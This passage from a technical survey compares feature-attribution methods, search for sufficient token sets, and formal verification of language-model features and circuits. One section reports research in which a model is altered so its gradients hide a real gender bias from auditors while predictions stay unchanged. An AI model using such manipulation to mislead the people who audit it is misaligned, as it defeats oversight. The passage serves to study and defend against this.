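Both $f$ and $g$ are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness each gets a score of 1. But near the input, $f$ is increasing and $g$ is decreasing, so you can't tell from the score alone whether raising $x$ slightly would raise or lower the output.

The same construction works with many inputs. Some network in the class depends on only one of them near the point of interest, and changing its function elsewhere can give that input any score without affecting the network's behaviour near the point. So for any two kinds of behaviour near the point, there are two networks that show them and have the same score for that input.

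Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a test. A person sees the scores and must decide whether the model behaves in way A or way B near the input. Let $p_A$ be the probability of answering correctly for the hardest model of type A, and $p_B$ the same for type B. Then

$$p_A + p_B \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2, so no way of reading the scores beats guessing on this measure. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that the scores are random or that half of all explanations are wrong.

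Networks trained in practice might be easier to interpret, so the researchers also tested ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to chance on images. None of the datasets contained text.

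The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they aren't complete. In the example above, the gradients are 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, which correctly distinguishes the two. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always detect whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, but replacing a word is a much larger change.

The theorem concerns behaviour near the input, so it doesn't directly settle whether scores can identify sufficient contexts. If the context has only one token and the baseline is padding, integrated gradients do show whether the feature would fire if padding replaced the token, because subtracting the token's score from the activation gives the activation on padding.

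This stops working with two tokens. In the earlier "don't" and "can't" example, the feature that needs only one of the words and the feature that needs both had the same activation and the same integrated gradients, so no rule based only on these numbers can determine whether one word is sufficient.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model enough times to answer it. They estimate, for example, that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect whether an output is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, assuming a limit on how fast the output can change. Checking whether one set of tokens is padding-sufficient takes only one run because the question is much narrower.

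### Rankings that change after retraining

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) also proves an impossibility result: no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to every model, stable under retraining, and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs, not that scores add up. The paper says the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues proves that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but this is a mistake, since integrated gradients satisfy both.

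To prove this, suppose a lender trains the same kind of model twice, and one model relies more on income while the other relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking must put one of these inputs first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is wrong about one model. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. Averaging the scores from at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but it leaves equally important inputs tied.

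This limit applies to any ranking, including one from leave-one-out. It matters less for explaining a feature, because the explanation only has to hold for the trained model that contains the feature. It would matter if someone used a single neuron to argue that models trained on similar text generally rely on "don't" more than on a word that usually appears with it.

### Gradients can hide what a model uses

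A developer can also deliberately change a model's gradients while leaving its predictions almost unchanged. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues did this in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) by combining BERT classifiers with a small network that had steep gradients at chosen words but little influence on the output. The combined sentiment classifier matched the original's predictions 99% of the time.

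The goal of one experiment was to make the first word of every text look important. The table shows the share of film-review sentences in which the first word received the highest score.

| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.3% | 99.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% |

Integrated gradients were harder to manipulate because they depend on the total change in the model's output between the baseline and the text, which the alteration barely affected. The manipulation worked better when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients. The first word then received the highest score in 47.8% of the sentences, but in only 5.6% of the examples in a task about how two sentences relate.

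The researchers also altered a model to hide a real bias. They first trained a classifier to distinguish biographies of surgeons from those of physicians, using data that strongly linked gender to profession. Gender pronouns initially had gradient scores 15% above average. After the alteration, their gradient scores were 56% below average, but integrated gradients still gave them high scores.

Input reduction was also vulnerable. In the sentiment task, the share of common words such as "the" and "of" in the reduced inputs rose from 21.7% to 61.5%. These inputs still preserved the altered model's prediction, so the words were sufficient under deletion. The manipulation affected which of many sufficient sets the procedure found. An auditor who looked at only one set could get a true explanation and still miss the bias.

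Wang and colleagues describe their attack as a worst case, and someone studying features in an unaltered model has no reason to expect it. They note that misleading gradients don't affect methods that use only the model's outputs, such as anchors, though other attacks might. They recommend that auditors use several methods.

### Using scores to decide what to test

The strongest defence of saliency is that the scores can guide a search that checks every step by running the model, whether or not they are explanations themselves. Kramár and colleagues used gradients this way to shortlist model components, and input reduction does the same for words.

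Repeatedly deleting tokens from a 100-token context can take as many as 5,050 runs. Using gradients to choose the deletions reduces this to about 100 forward and 100 backward passes. Feng and colleagues found that they removed the same words in their experiments whether they used gradients or leave-one-out.

Recomputing the gradients after each deletion also corrects for some interactions. For the "bark" feature, the formula used earlier gives gradients of 1 for "dog", 0 for "tree" and 1 for "loud". The search therefore removes "tree" first. "Loud" mattered only because it cancelled the effect of "tree", so its gradient is now 0 and the search removes it too. This leaves "dog", the smallest padding-sufficient context. The earlier example of the deletion algorithm tried to delete "loud" first and ended with both "dog" and "loud".

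If the activation is saturated, all three gradients are 0 and give no guidance about what to delete. The search may then take longer or end with a larger set, but the feature will still fire on any set it returns.

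## Head-to-head tests of saliency and search

Researchers can test whether the highest-scoring tokens are enough on their own by keeping those tokens, replacing the rest and measuring how much of the model's output remains. They have often done this for a model's predictions, and several have compared saliency with a direct search for the best tokens.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Most of these experiments use two scores from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Let $f(x)$ be the quantity to explain, such as the probability of the predicted class. Let $S$ be the tokens that the explanation selects, and $p$ the replacement text. Then

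$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_S; p_{\bar S}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(p_S; x_{\bar S}).$$

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the selected tokens preserve most of the output. The score is negative if the model is more confident on those tokens than on the full text. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means removing the selected tokens greatly reduces the output. Studies usually average each score over explanations of several lengths.

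For a feature, $f$ is the activation $a$. If the threshold is half the activation in the full text, a set is padding-sufficient exactly when its sufficiency score is at most half of that activation.

The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can disagree. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 if either "don't" or "can't" is present, and the text contains both. Keeping only "don't" preserves the activation, so sufficiency is 0, the best score. Removing only "don't" changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst score. If the feature needs both words, selecting only "don't" gives 1 on both scores, the worst for sufficiency and the best for comprehensiveness.

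Both scores depend on the replacement rule. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to six models and says to compare results only under identical perturbations.

### Building an explanation one token at a time

In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) looked for the fewest context tokens from which GPT-2 Large still predicts the same next word. Their method, greedy rationalisation, starts with only the token just before the predicted word. It tries adding each of the other context tokens, keeps the one that most raises the probability of that word, and repeats until the word is the model's first choice. In a sentence about the Supreme Court rejecting a challenge to the death penalty, "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" were enough to predict "constitutionality".

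For comparison, they added tokens in order of saliency score until the set was sufficient. Both methods therefore produce sufficient sets, and the better one needs fewer tokens. This test is more favorable to saliency than ordinary truncation, which sets a cut-off without checking whether the remaining tokens preserve the output.

The first test used 175 short passages, each with one word that determines the completion and an irrelevant sentence in brackets. In one passage, the narrator lands in Japan, describes a dream about a grandmother, and then mentions staying in the capital, which GPT-2 completes with "Tokyo". An exhaustive search found the smallest sufficient context for 40 passages that needed at most six tokens.

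| Method | Tokens needed | Multiple of the minimum | Sets with no irrelevant-sentence tokens | Tokens needed without extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalisation | 7.1 | 1.2 | 43% | 13.1 |
| Attention, averaged over all layers | 14.5 | 2.6 | 2% | 19.5 |
| Gradient norm | 22.5 | 4.1 | 6% | 24.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 5.2 | 0% | 34.9 |
| Gradient times input | 38.0 | 7.4 | 1% | 41.1 |

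Nearly every set contained the deciding word, whichever method produced it. The saliency methods just needed many more tokens to restore the prediction.

The last column matters most for features. GPT-2 had not been trained on texts with gaps. Given only the word "the" at any position except the first, it predicted another "the". Vafa and colleagues therefore trained it further, using the full context half the time and a random selection of tokens the other half. This took 15 hours on one GPU and didn't harm its ordinary predictions, but like other retraining, it could change the feature being explained. Without the extra training, greedy rationalisation still needed the fewest tokens, but its sets were almost twice as long.

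A harder test used 107 passages from Lambada, where people need the wider passage to guess the last word. Greedy rationalisation needed 17.9 tokens on average, averaged attention 48.7, and the three gradient methods between 60 and 68. However, the first five tokens chosen by averaged attention matched human choices better than greedy rationalisation's first five. In a translation experiment, greedy rationalisation and gradient norms were about equally accurate in the first source word they picked (64% and 63%), but the full greedy sets were less than half as long as the gradient-norm sets.

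So saliency was fairly good at finding the first important token but poor at completing the set. One likely reason is that a fixed ranking can't adjust to what the set already contains. If "don't" and "can't" give the model the same information, both may rank above a third word that is also necessary for the prediction. Greedy rationalisation re-evaluates every remaining token after each addition, so it can skip the redundant word.

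### Giving both approaches the same compute

Search runs the model many times, so it might outperform saliency only because it uses more computation. Hase and colleagues controlled for this by allowing each method about 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. They used BERT classifiers and 500 texts from each of six datasets, and hid tokens by blocking attention to them.

The best method tested was parallel local search, which starts ten searches from random sets of tokens of the permitted size. Each search tries swapping a selected token for a hidden one, runs the model, and keeps the swap only if the score improves. The table gives sufficiency in percentage points for classifiers with ordinary training. "Random search" means trying random sets and keeping the best.

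| Dataset | Integrated gradients | LIME | Anchors | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 43.8 | 20.0 | 11.9 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| BoolQ | 20.8 | 2.2 | 12.0 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| FEVER | 9.7 | −0.2 | 6.2 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| MultiRC | 13.2 | −5.2 | 5.4 | −7.4 | −10.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 1.2 | −16.1 | 7.1 | −17.1 | −20.8 |

Integrated gradients did worse than random search on every dataset in the table. On the sixth dataset, film reviews short enough for exhaustive search, parallel local search matched the best possible sufficiency.

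Random search does well on SNLI partly because its texts are short. A text of 24 tokens has only 276 possible pairs of tokens, so 1,000 random tries will cover most of them. A 480-token document has about $10^{40}$ sets of 24 tokens, so a search that uses the results of earlier tries can improve more on random search.

The equal budget favours search in one respect, because one LIME ranking of the tokens gives explanations of every length, whereas a search must start again for each length. Hase and colleagues therefore also split the 1,000 passes among four lengths. Search methods still beat LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons, and LIME won eight. LIME did best on comprehensiveness, and Hase and colleagues suggest it for that purpose when someone has little compute and needs explanations of many lengths.

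A plain gradient did far worse than LIME, with a sufficiency score of 59.4 on SNLI, but it used only one forward and one backward pass. It also measured saliency in an unusual way, by summing the derivative's components rather than using the gradient norm or gradient times input.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, tested a different search on a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews. Their beam search ranks the words in a review from most to least important. At each step, it extends each of the best partial rankings with each remaining word in turn, then keeps the extended rankings with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

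| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.212 | 0.218 |
| Gradient norm | 0.108 | 0.327 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.044 | 0.525 |
| LIME | 0.033 | 0.682 |
| Beam search | 0.020 | 0.740 |

Beam search took 4.37 seconds per review when it kept 100 partial rankings, compared with 4.75 for LIME. Keeping only one took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME on both scores. These timings are for reviews averaging 19 words. With one partial ranking, a text of $L$ words requires about $L(L+1)$ runs, or 380 for 19 words and a million for 1,000. Beam search only approximates the best ranking, and *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports that leave-one-out occasionally beats it.

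### Optimising the score that judges the result

Search has an advantage in these comparisons because it optimises the score that researchers use to judge it. A measure stops being a good one once people optimise it (Goodhart's law), so a search might find words that happen to preserve the output on a few odd inputs but have little to do with how the model normally works.

Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this. Their beam search did well on other measures but didn't always score best. Removing words in the order it ranked them changed the classifier's decision after 25.2% of the words, compared with 28.1% for LIME and 54.5% for gradient norms. But LIME's scores agreed better with the effect of removing each word separately. Randomly changing the rankings reduced the beam search's lead but didn't eliminate it.

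They also trained classifiers on reviews with random labels and planted text that revealed the label, so that an accurate classifier had to use the planted text. When only positive reviews contained a planted sentence, 92% of the beam search's top words came from it, compared with 84% for LIME and 77% for gradient norms. When both classes had planted sentences, the figures were 67% for beam search, 72% for LIME and 70% for gradient norms. Zhou and Shah attribute the difference to a mismatch between the scores and the planted rule, since deleting a positive sentence doesn't insert a negative one. Search's advantage therefore depends partly on whether deletion is the right test.

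Supporters of search can reply that optimising sufficiency is reasonable if sufficiency is the aim. Someone who wants to know which tokens keep a feature firing has no reason to prefer saliency's indirect estimate to a set of tokens already tested on the model and found sufficient.

De Cao and colleagues had raised a different objection, using a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search could delete everything except one 8 without changing the answer, even though the model had counted all the digits. Hase and colleagues respond that if the best-scoring explanation is unsatisfying, the fault is in the objective, not the search.

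Strict sufficiency supports this reply. If the digits outside the explanation can be changed rather than deleted, the explanation of a ten-digit sequence with six 8s and four 1s must include all six 8s. It still leaves out the 1s, because a sufficient explanation doesn't have to include everything the model processed.

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) shows how much a test's result depends on what an explanation is expected to highlight. Hao set the weights of small networks by hand, so the rule each one followed was known. Two of the networks detected patterns such as an "a" followed at some point by a "b". For the input "aacb", Hao expected an explanation to highlight both copies of "a" and the "b". Occlusion, three gradient methods and a method that passes credit back layer by layer all produced wrong highlights in the experiments. A minimal sufficient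 context would also fail this test, because it would include only one "a" and the "b", which are enough to match the pattern.

### Irrelevant text in long prompts

The early studies used small models or short texts. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. They put a sentence containing a made-up password inside a long irrelevant passage and asked for the password at the end. They counted the system prompt, the password sentence and the question as relevant, and measured the share of each method's total score that fell on these parts.

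The tests covered six existing methods on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Two of the six use gradients directly. At 10,000 tokens, tested on the Mistral and Qwen models, every existing method put more than 94% of its score on irrelevant text.

The table shows the relevant share for Mistral and the results of a separate test on Qwen3-14B. In that test, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and measured how often the model still answered questions correctly.

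| Method | Relevant share, 1,000 tokens | Relevant share, 10,000 tokens | Correct with 50% of tokens | Correct with 10% | Correct with 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2% | 0.7% | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 1.8% | 79.3% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% | 80.9% | 54.1% | 34.1% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 81.2% | 56.0% | 36.2% |
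| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

AtMan changes the model's attention to each token and measures the effect. AT2, introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), uses deletion experiments to learn how much weight to give each attention head, then scores new texts from attention alone. ABO, the new method of Zhang and colleagues, adds an adjustable attention bias to every token and optimises the biases to make the answer more likely while penalising their total size.

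The figure of over 90% is weaker evidence against truncation than it seems. Suppose a 10,000-token prompt has 72 relevant tokens that each score 8, while every other token scores 1. Irrelevant text then gets 94.5% of the total score, but keeping the 72 highest-scoring tokens would still recover exactly the relevant ones. The measure also relies on the irrelevant passage having no effect on the answer's probability, which the researchers didn't test by removing the passage.

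The document test is better evidence because it depends only on the ranking. Gradients did almost as well as the other methods when half the tokens remained, but much worse when only 5% remained. Explanations of features need to be short, so the results at 5% and 10% are more relevant.

In other recent tests of sufficiency, the methods scored closer together. *DePass* (2025), which introduces another attribution method, found gradient and attention methods about equally good. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tested attribution methods on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Its own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average on a measure related to comprehensiveness but not on one related to sufficiency, where plain saliency, attention or integrated gradients sometimes did better. A method's rank on one measure therefore doesn't reliably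 predict its rank on the other.

### Finding out which text a model used

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) used texts that contradict what a model has learned. For instance, a passage says that Newport County, a Welsh football club, is based in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it relied on memory. Some prompts had two passages with different answers. The study covered five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families.

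Sun and colleagues compared four methods: integrated gradients, attention, replacing one token at a time with padding, and MechLight, which uses the attention weights of the head that most favours the model's answer over the alternative. They tested whether each method's five highest scores revealed where the answer came from. With a single contradictory passage, padding typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty about the answer's source, MechLight about 17%, and integrated gradients and attention only about 9% each.

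Integrated gradients did much better at finding the answer word itself, which typically ranked about third. So a token can rank highly because it names the answer, even when the pattern of scores is little evidence of whether the model used the passage.

MechLight did best overall, but it had some advantage in this test. It selects its head using the candidate answers and the answer the model gave, so the selection already contains information about the source that the highlights are meant to reveal.

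All four methods became less accurate as passages grew longer. With two long passages, padding and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, while the attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. Swapping the passages didn't remove these biases. Comparisons of saliency with suffix search should therefore vary the position of the deciding words, because suffix search always starts with the latest text.

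### From outputs to features

Nearly all of these experiments explain a model's output rather than its features. The finding most likely to carry over to features is that a ranking can place important tokens first and still not produce a short sufficient set. This happens because tokens interact, and features also respond to combinations of words.

Results could differ between classifiers and sparse latents. A classifier always chooses some class, so a few leftover words may preserve its choice simply because the model was already biased toward that class. Sparse latents are usually inactive, so a set of tokens is less likely to pass the sufficiency test by chance.

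The inactivity also makes greedy addition harder. A word's probability usually changes a little with each added token, so the algorithm can use these changes to choose which token to add. But a latent that needs three words stays at exactly zero until all three are present, so the first two choices would be arbitrary. Searching by deletion avoids this problem, as does measuring the latent's value before the autoencoder sets weak values to zero.

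*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) does examine internal components, but it tests which of them matter for the output, not which words activate them. It compares gradients with masks learned by optimisation, using a score that is higher when the selected components better preserve the model's behaviour. For attention heads and MLPs on an addition task, its learned masks scored 1.89, integrated gradients 1.20 and gradient times input 0.14, with the same number of backward passes. Two older mask-learning methods scored 1.30 and 1.40, only slightly above integrated gradients. Optimisation can therefore help inside a model too, but the size of the gain depends on the optimiser.

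### The missing comparison

A direct test would apply saliency truncation, suffix search and subset search to the same feature firings. It should cover neurons, autoencoder latents and transcoder latents from early and late layers, with both weak and strong activations. Features that fire on the pivot alone should go into a separate group, because they need no context and every method would succeed on them.

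The saliency methods should include gradient norm, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Suffix search could follow *Neuron to Graph*, with padding in place of unneeded words inside the suffix. Subset search could use repeated deletion and parallel local search. Random sets of the same size would show how much of each result is due to chance, and random search would show what extra runs achieve without a strategy. Researchers should report results at equal explanation lengths and compute to keep the comparison fair.

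The first score would be retained activation, the activation on the selected tokens divided by the activation on the full text. This test should include at least one replacement rule that the search didn't use, since Pham and colleagues found that explanations score better under the rule used to produce them.

The second score would be precision on new text. Precision is the share of passages on which the feature fires, among those that contain the pivot and, somewhere before it, the selected tokens in the same order. Researchers should also report recall, because a long list of exact words could have high precision but match few of the passages on which the feature fires.

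The new passages shouldn't come only from a stored list of strong activations, which can omit a latent's strongest trigger. Liu and colleagues found a latent that activated most strongly in short templates on the programming keyword "endforeach", which appeared in none of the stored examples. Adding near misses like the ones they had a language model write would make the precision test harder.

If subset search retained more activation than saliency but was no more precise, its advantage would probably come from exploiting the replacement rule. If it did better on both scores, gradients would be useful mainly for speeding up the search. If saliency were more precise despite retaining less activation, it would give a label-writer better evidence.

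The experiment is computationally feasible. A search that runs the model 1,000 times per passage would process about 1.3 billion tokens for 1,000 features, with 20 passages per feature and 64 context tokens per passage. Golimblevskaia and colleagues searched 2.3 billion tokens just to collect the passages for their larger CircuitLens test.

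## Proving sufficiency with verification tools

Running the model on examples can refute a claim of strict sufficiency, but it can't prove one unless the examples cover every allowed replacement text. Neural network verifiers are designed to prove such claims by analyzing the network's weights. La Malfa and colleagues used one on small text classifiers, but researchers have mostly tested later methods on images, where an allowed change is a small shift in pixel brightness. Applying a verifier to a language model feature would mean checking the feature's activation at the pivot instead of a classifier's output.

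### How a verifier works

A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property, such as $a(z) \ge \tau$. It returns a proof that the property holds for every allowed input, a counterexample, or the answer "unknown".

The basic technique is bound propagation, which works out the range of values each unit can take, one layer at a time. Consider an invented feature with two hidden units that both detect "tree":

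$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{dog} + h_1 - h_2), \qquad h_1 = h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{tree}).$$

One hidden unit raises the activation and the other lowers it by the same amount, so the activation depends only on "dog". Let the threshold be 1/2. Suppose we keep "dog" and let "tree" take any value from 0 to 1. Each hidden unit then ranges from 0 to 1. If the verifier treats these ranges as independent, the lowest possible activation is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. This is below the threshold, so the proof fails, although the real activation is always 1.

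Linear bounds avoid this error by recording how each unit depends on the inputs. Both hidden units equal "tree", so they cancel and the lower bound is 1. But linear bounds can be loose too. If a ReLU's input $z$ ranges from −1 to 1, the usual upper bound on its output is $(z+1)/2$. At $z = 0$ this gives 1/2, while the true output is 0. These errors build up over many layers.

Branching splits a problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Both hidden units are 0 if "tree" is absent and 1 if it is present. The activation is 1 either way, which completes the proof. Verifiers for ReLU networks often branch on whether a unit is on or off, because the network is linear once every unit's state is known. With $m$ undecided units, there are up to $2^m$ cases.

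A complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. A verifier that relies on bounds alone is faster but may return "unknown". Showing that the feature can stop firing requires an input on which it stops, so an "unknown" result isn't evidence that it can.

### One query per token

The deletion algorithm can query a verifier once for each context token to check whether the feature always fires when that token and all the tokens already dropped can vary. The algorithm drops the token only if the verifier finds a proof. It keeps the token if the verifier returns "unknown", so a weak verifier can make an explanation longer than necessary but never insufficient.

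Each query has to build on the previous answers. In "We don't and can't stop", the neuron keeps firing if either "don't" or "can't" varies alone, but not if both vary. Proving separately that each word can vary therefore doesn't justify dropping both.

*VeriX* applied this procedure to images in 2022, with a limit of five minutes per query. For handwritten digits with 784 pixels, where each free pixel could change by up to 5%, a complete verifier took 175 seconds and gave explanations averaging 180.6 pixels. A verifier that used only bounds took 106 seconds, but its explanations averaged 330.8 pixels. The difference in size was much smaller for traffic signs (357.0 against 385.2 pixels), where pixels could change by only 0.5% and bounds were often enough.

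The order of the queries also mattered. Testing the least influential pixels first gave the average of 180.6 for digits, while a random order gave 294.2. Saliency scores could supply a similar order for tokens without weakening the guarantee, since the verifier would still check every deletion.

### Proofs on a simplified network

Queries are faster on smaller networks. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) shrink the network by merging units that behave similarly on the allowed inputs and replacing them with the range of values they can take. The smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output.

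A proof on the simplified network therefore also holds for the original. If the whole range is above the threshold, so is the original activation. The reverse doesn't hold, because the range may extend below the threshold even when the original activation never does.

For the "dog" and "tree" feature, replacing $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their ranges allows any activation from 0 to 2 when "tree" can vary, so the proof that "dog" is sufficient fails. If we keep "tree" as well, both hidden units are exactly 1 and the proof succeeds. The explanation {dog, tree} is therefore minimal for the simplified network. It is also sufficient for the original network, but not minimal, because "dog" alone is enough there.

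To recover minimality, the method takes the counterexample from each failed proof on the simplified network and runs it on the original. If the original's prediction changes, the input has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the method restores some of the merged units and tries again. It starts with 10% of the units and adds 10 percentage points at a time. In the worst case it returns to the full network, so it ends with the same explanation as ordinary deletion in the same order.

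The table compares the two approaches. The last two columns show the average number of pixels in the explanation when a time limit stopped the search. The limit was 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 10,000 for traffic signs. The weight counts are calculated from the published layer sizes.

| Images | Weights | Full search: ordinary / simplified | Pixels at limit: ordinary | Pixels at limit: simplified |
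|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.4 million | 208 s / 122 s | 408.7 | 204.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2 million | 1,838 s / 1,181 s | 448.7 | 308.2 |
| Traffic signs | 0.6 million | 23,504 s / 10,235 s | 502.4 | 230.6 |

The slowest case took almost three hours per image, even though each brightness value could change by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. For digits, raising the allowed change from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 to 219 pixels.

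Bassan and colleagues also tried a small medical text classifier, where explanations averaged 6.67 inputs and took less than a second. But they allowed only small shifts in an embedding of the input, so the result doesn't cover replacing one word with another.

### Dropping many inputs at once

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use linear bounds to drop whole batches of inputs. For a feature, the method would start with a linear function $L$ that is never above the activation on any allowed text. Let $c_j$ be the most that changing input $j$ could lower $L$. It is then safe to drop every input in a set $A$ if

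$$L(x) - \sum_{j \in A} c_j \ge \tau.$$

The sum accounts for the inputs changing together, so it avoids the mistake of combining separate proofs for "don't" and "can't". A feature has only one threshold, so dropping the inputs with the smallest $c_j$ first gives the largest batch that this bound allows. A classifier with many classes has a separate condition for each rival class, which makes finding the largest batch NP-hard. Boumazouza and colleagues use a fast approximation that came close to the best batch in their tests.

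The bounds are tighter if fewer inputs can change, so the method computes them assuming that at most $m$ inputs will change. It then drops a batch of at most $m$ inputs and recomputes the bounds with those inputs free. It tries different values of $m$ and repeats until it can't drop any more inputs.

The result is minimal only relative to the bounds. To measure how far it was from a truly minimal explanation, the researchers passed it to VeriX+, a faster successor to *VeriX* that uses a complete verifier. They did this on four small networks, two of which had two hidden layers of ten units each. Each cell below gives the average number of inputs kept and the time taken.

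| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280.2 in 13.9 s | 225.1 in 8.8 s | 224.4 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 159.8 in 56.7 s | 122.1 in 5.6 s | 113.5 in 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313.4 in 56.2 s | 332.7 in 5.3 s | 332.7 in 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338.3 in 185.0 s | 322.4 in 7.4 s | 322.4 in 138.1 s |

The exact step removed fewer than nine inputs on average, so the fast explanations were already close to minimal. The paper also reports a "distance to minimality" of 44 pixels for one digit network and 104 for the other. These figures appear to count the pixels still undecided before the exact step, which then kept most of them.

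The largest network, trained on CIFAR-10, was a ResNet (an image classifier with skip connections) with five convolutional layers. Each brightness value could change by at most 2/255, or less than 1%. A single round dropped an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, because the bounds were too loose. Repeated rounds dropped 476 and took about 32 minutes per image. For the full procedure, which adds a final check of individual pixels, the paper gives a lower average of 241 and doesn't explain the difference. Either way, the explanations contained more than half the image. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network, so nobody knows how far these explanations are from minimal.

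### Proofs about circuits

Other researchers have tried to prove claims about a model's internal parts, such as circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that reproduces its behaviour on some task. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. A verifier then checks that their outputs stay close for every input in a small continuous region.

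They compared these circuits with ones chosen by testing sampled inputs. Across four image datasets, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the sampled circuits stayed close to the full network throughout the region. All of the proved circuits did, and they had at most about three more components on average. The search took between 3 and 50 minutes on average with proofs, and less than a second with sampling.

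As with tokens, the replacement rule determines what deletion can guarantee. If the omitted components are set to zero, adding a component to a circuit can make it worse, much as keeping "tree" can stop the "bark" feature from firing under padding. Hadad and colleagues prove that deletion finds a subset-minimal circuit when the circuit must work for every value the omitted components could take. The proof requires that every combination of those values is possible and that the values come from a region that includes the tested inputs.

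All the networks in these experiments were vision models. The proofs also concern which components matter, so they don't identify the parts of an input that make a component activate.

### A checked circuit at GPT-2 scale

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proved properties of a circuit in a transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2. The circuit decides whether a single or double quotation mark should close a quotation.

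Two parts of a transformer make exact proofs difficult. Attention multiplies a query from one token by a key from another, and both can depend on unknown text. Layer normalisation, which rescales a token's numbers, involves a square root and a division. In a model with only about 8,000 parameters, Somani could encode trained attention for a solver directly. At GPT-2 scale, the resulting formulas were too hard to solve, so the work changed the model instead:

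- The starting model used simpler functions than GPT-2 for its attention weights and MLP units.
- Further training removed all 25 normalisation steps, with only a small loss of accuracy in predicting text.
- Short programs, which choose where to attend from the tokens and their positions, replaced two attention heads.
- A final round of training adjusted only how those two heads read and write information.

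The final circuit runs from the embeddings through the first MLP and one of the programmed heads to the output. The proofs cover 1,280 listed prompts and took 67 seconds. On every prompt, the circuit predicts the correct quotation mark, even if each number in the model's final internal state changes by up to 0.01. Each of the circuit's three connections is necessary for half the prompts.

The guarantee covers only the listed prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list. It concerns only the choice between the two quotation marks, not the rest of the vocabulary. It also applies to the modified model, and the original may work differently. With both heads chosen for replacement disabled and no programs installed yet, the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly, so it had another way to do the task.

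One can check the listed prompts without a verifier by running the model on each of them. The verification methods provided the guarantee for continuous changes to the internal state.

Earlier attempts to find exact circuits in the unprogrammed model also showed that samples can mislead. One circuit for closing brackets was correct on all 256 prompts used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. After further rounds of selection, the search found a bracket circuit that was correct on all 512 new test prompts, but it contained all 144 attention heads.

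### Turning attention into an automaton

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton reads a text one token at a time, moves between a finite number of states, and multiplies the weights of its moves. Established algorithms can test whether two weighted automata compute the same function.

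The construction first rewrites attention as a weighted average that is updated after each token. The update already gives the correct average, so the division at the end of the printed formula appears to be a mistake. The calculation also uses the final token's query from the start, so it requires the last token before it can process the others. This would be less of a problem for explaining a feature, where the pivot is known in advance.

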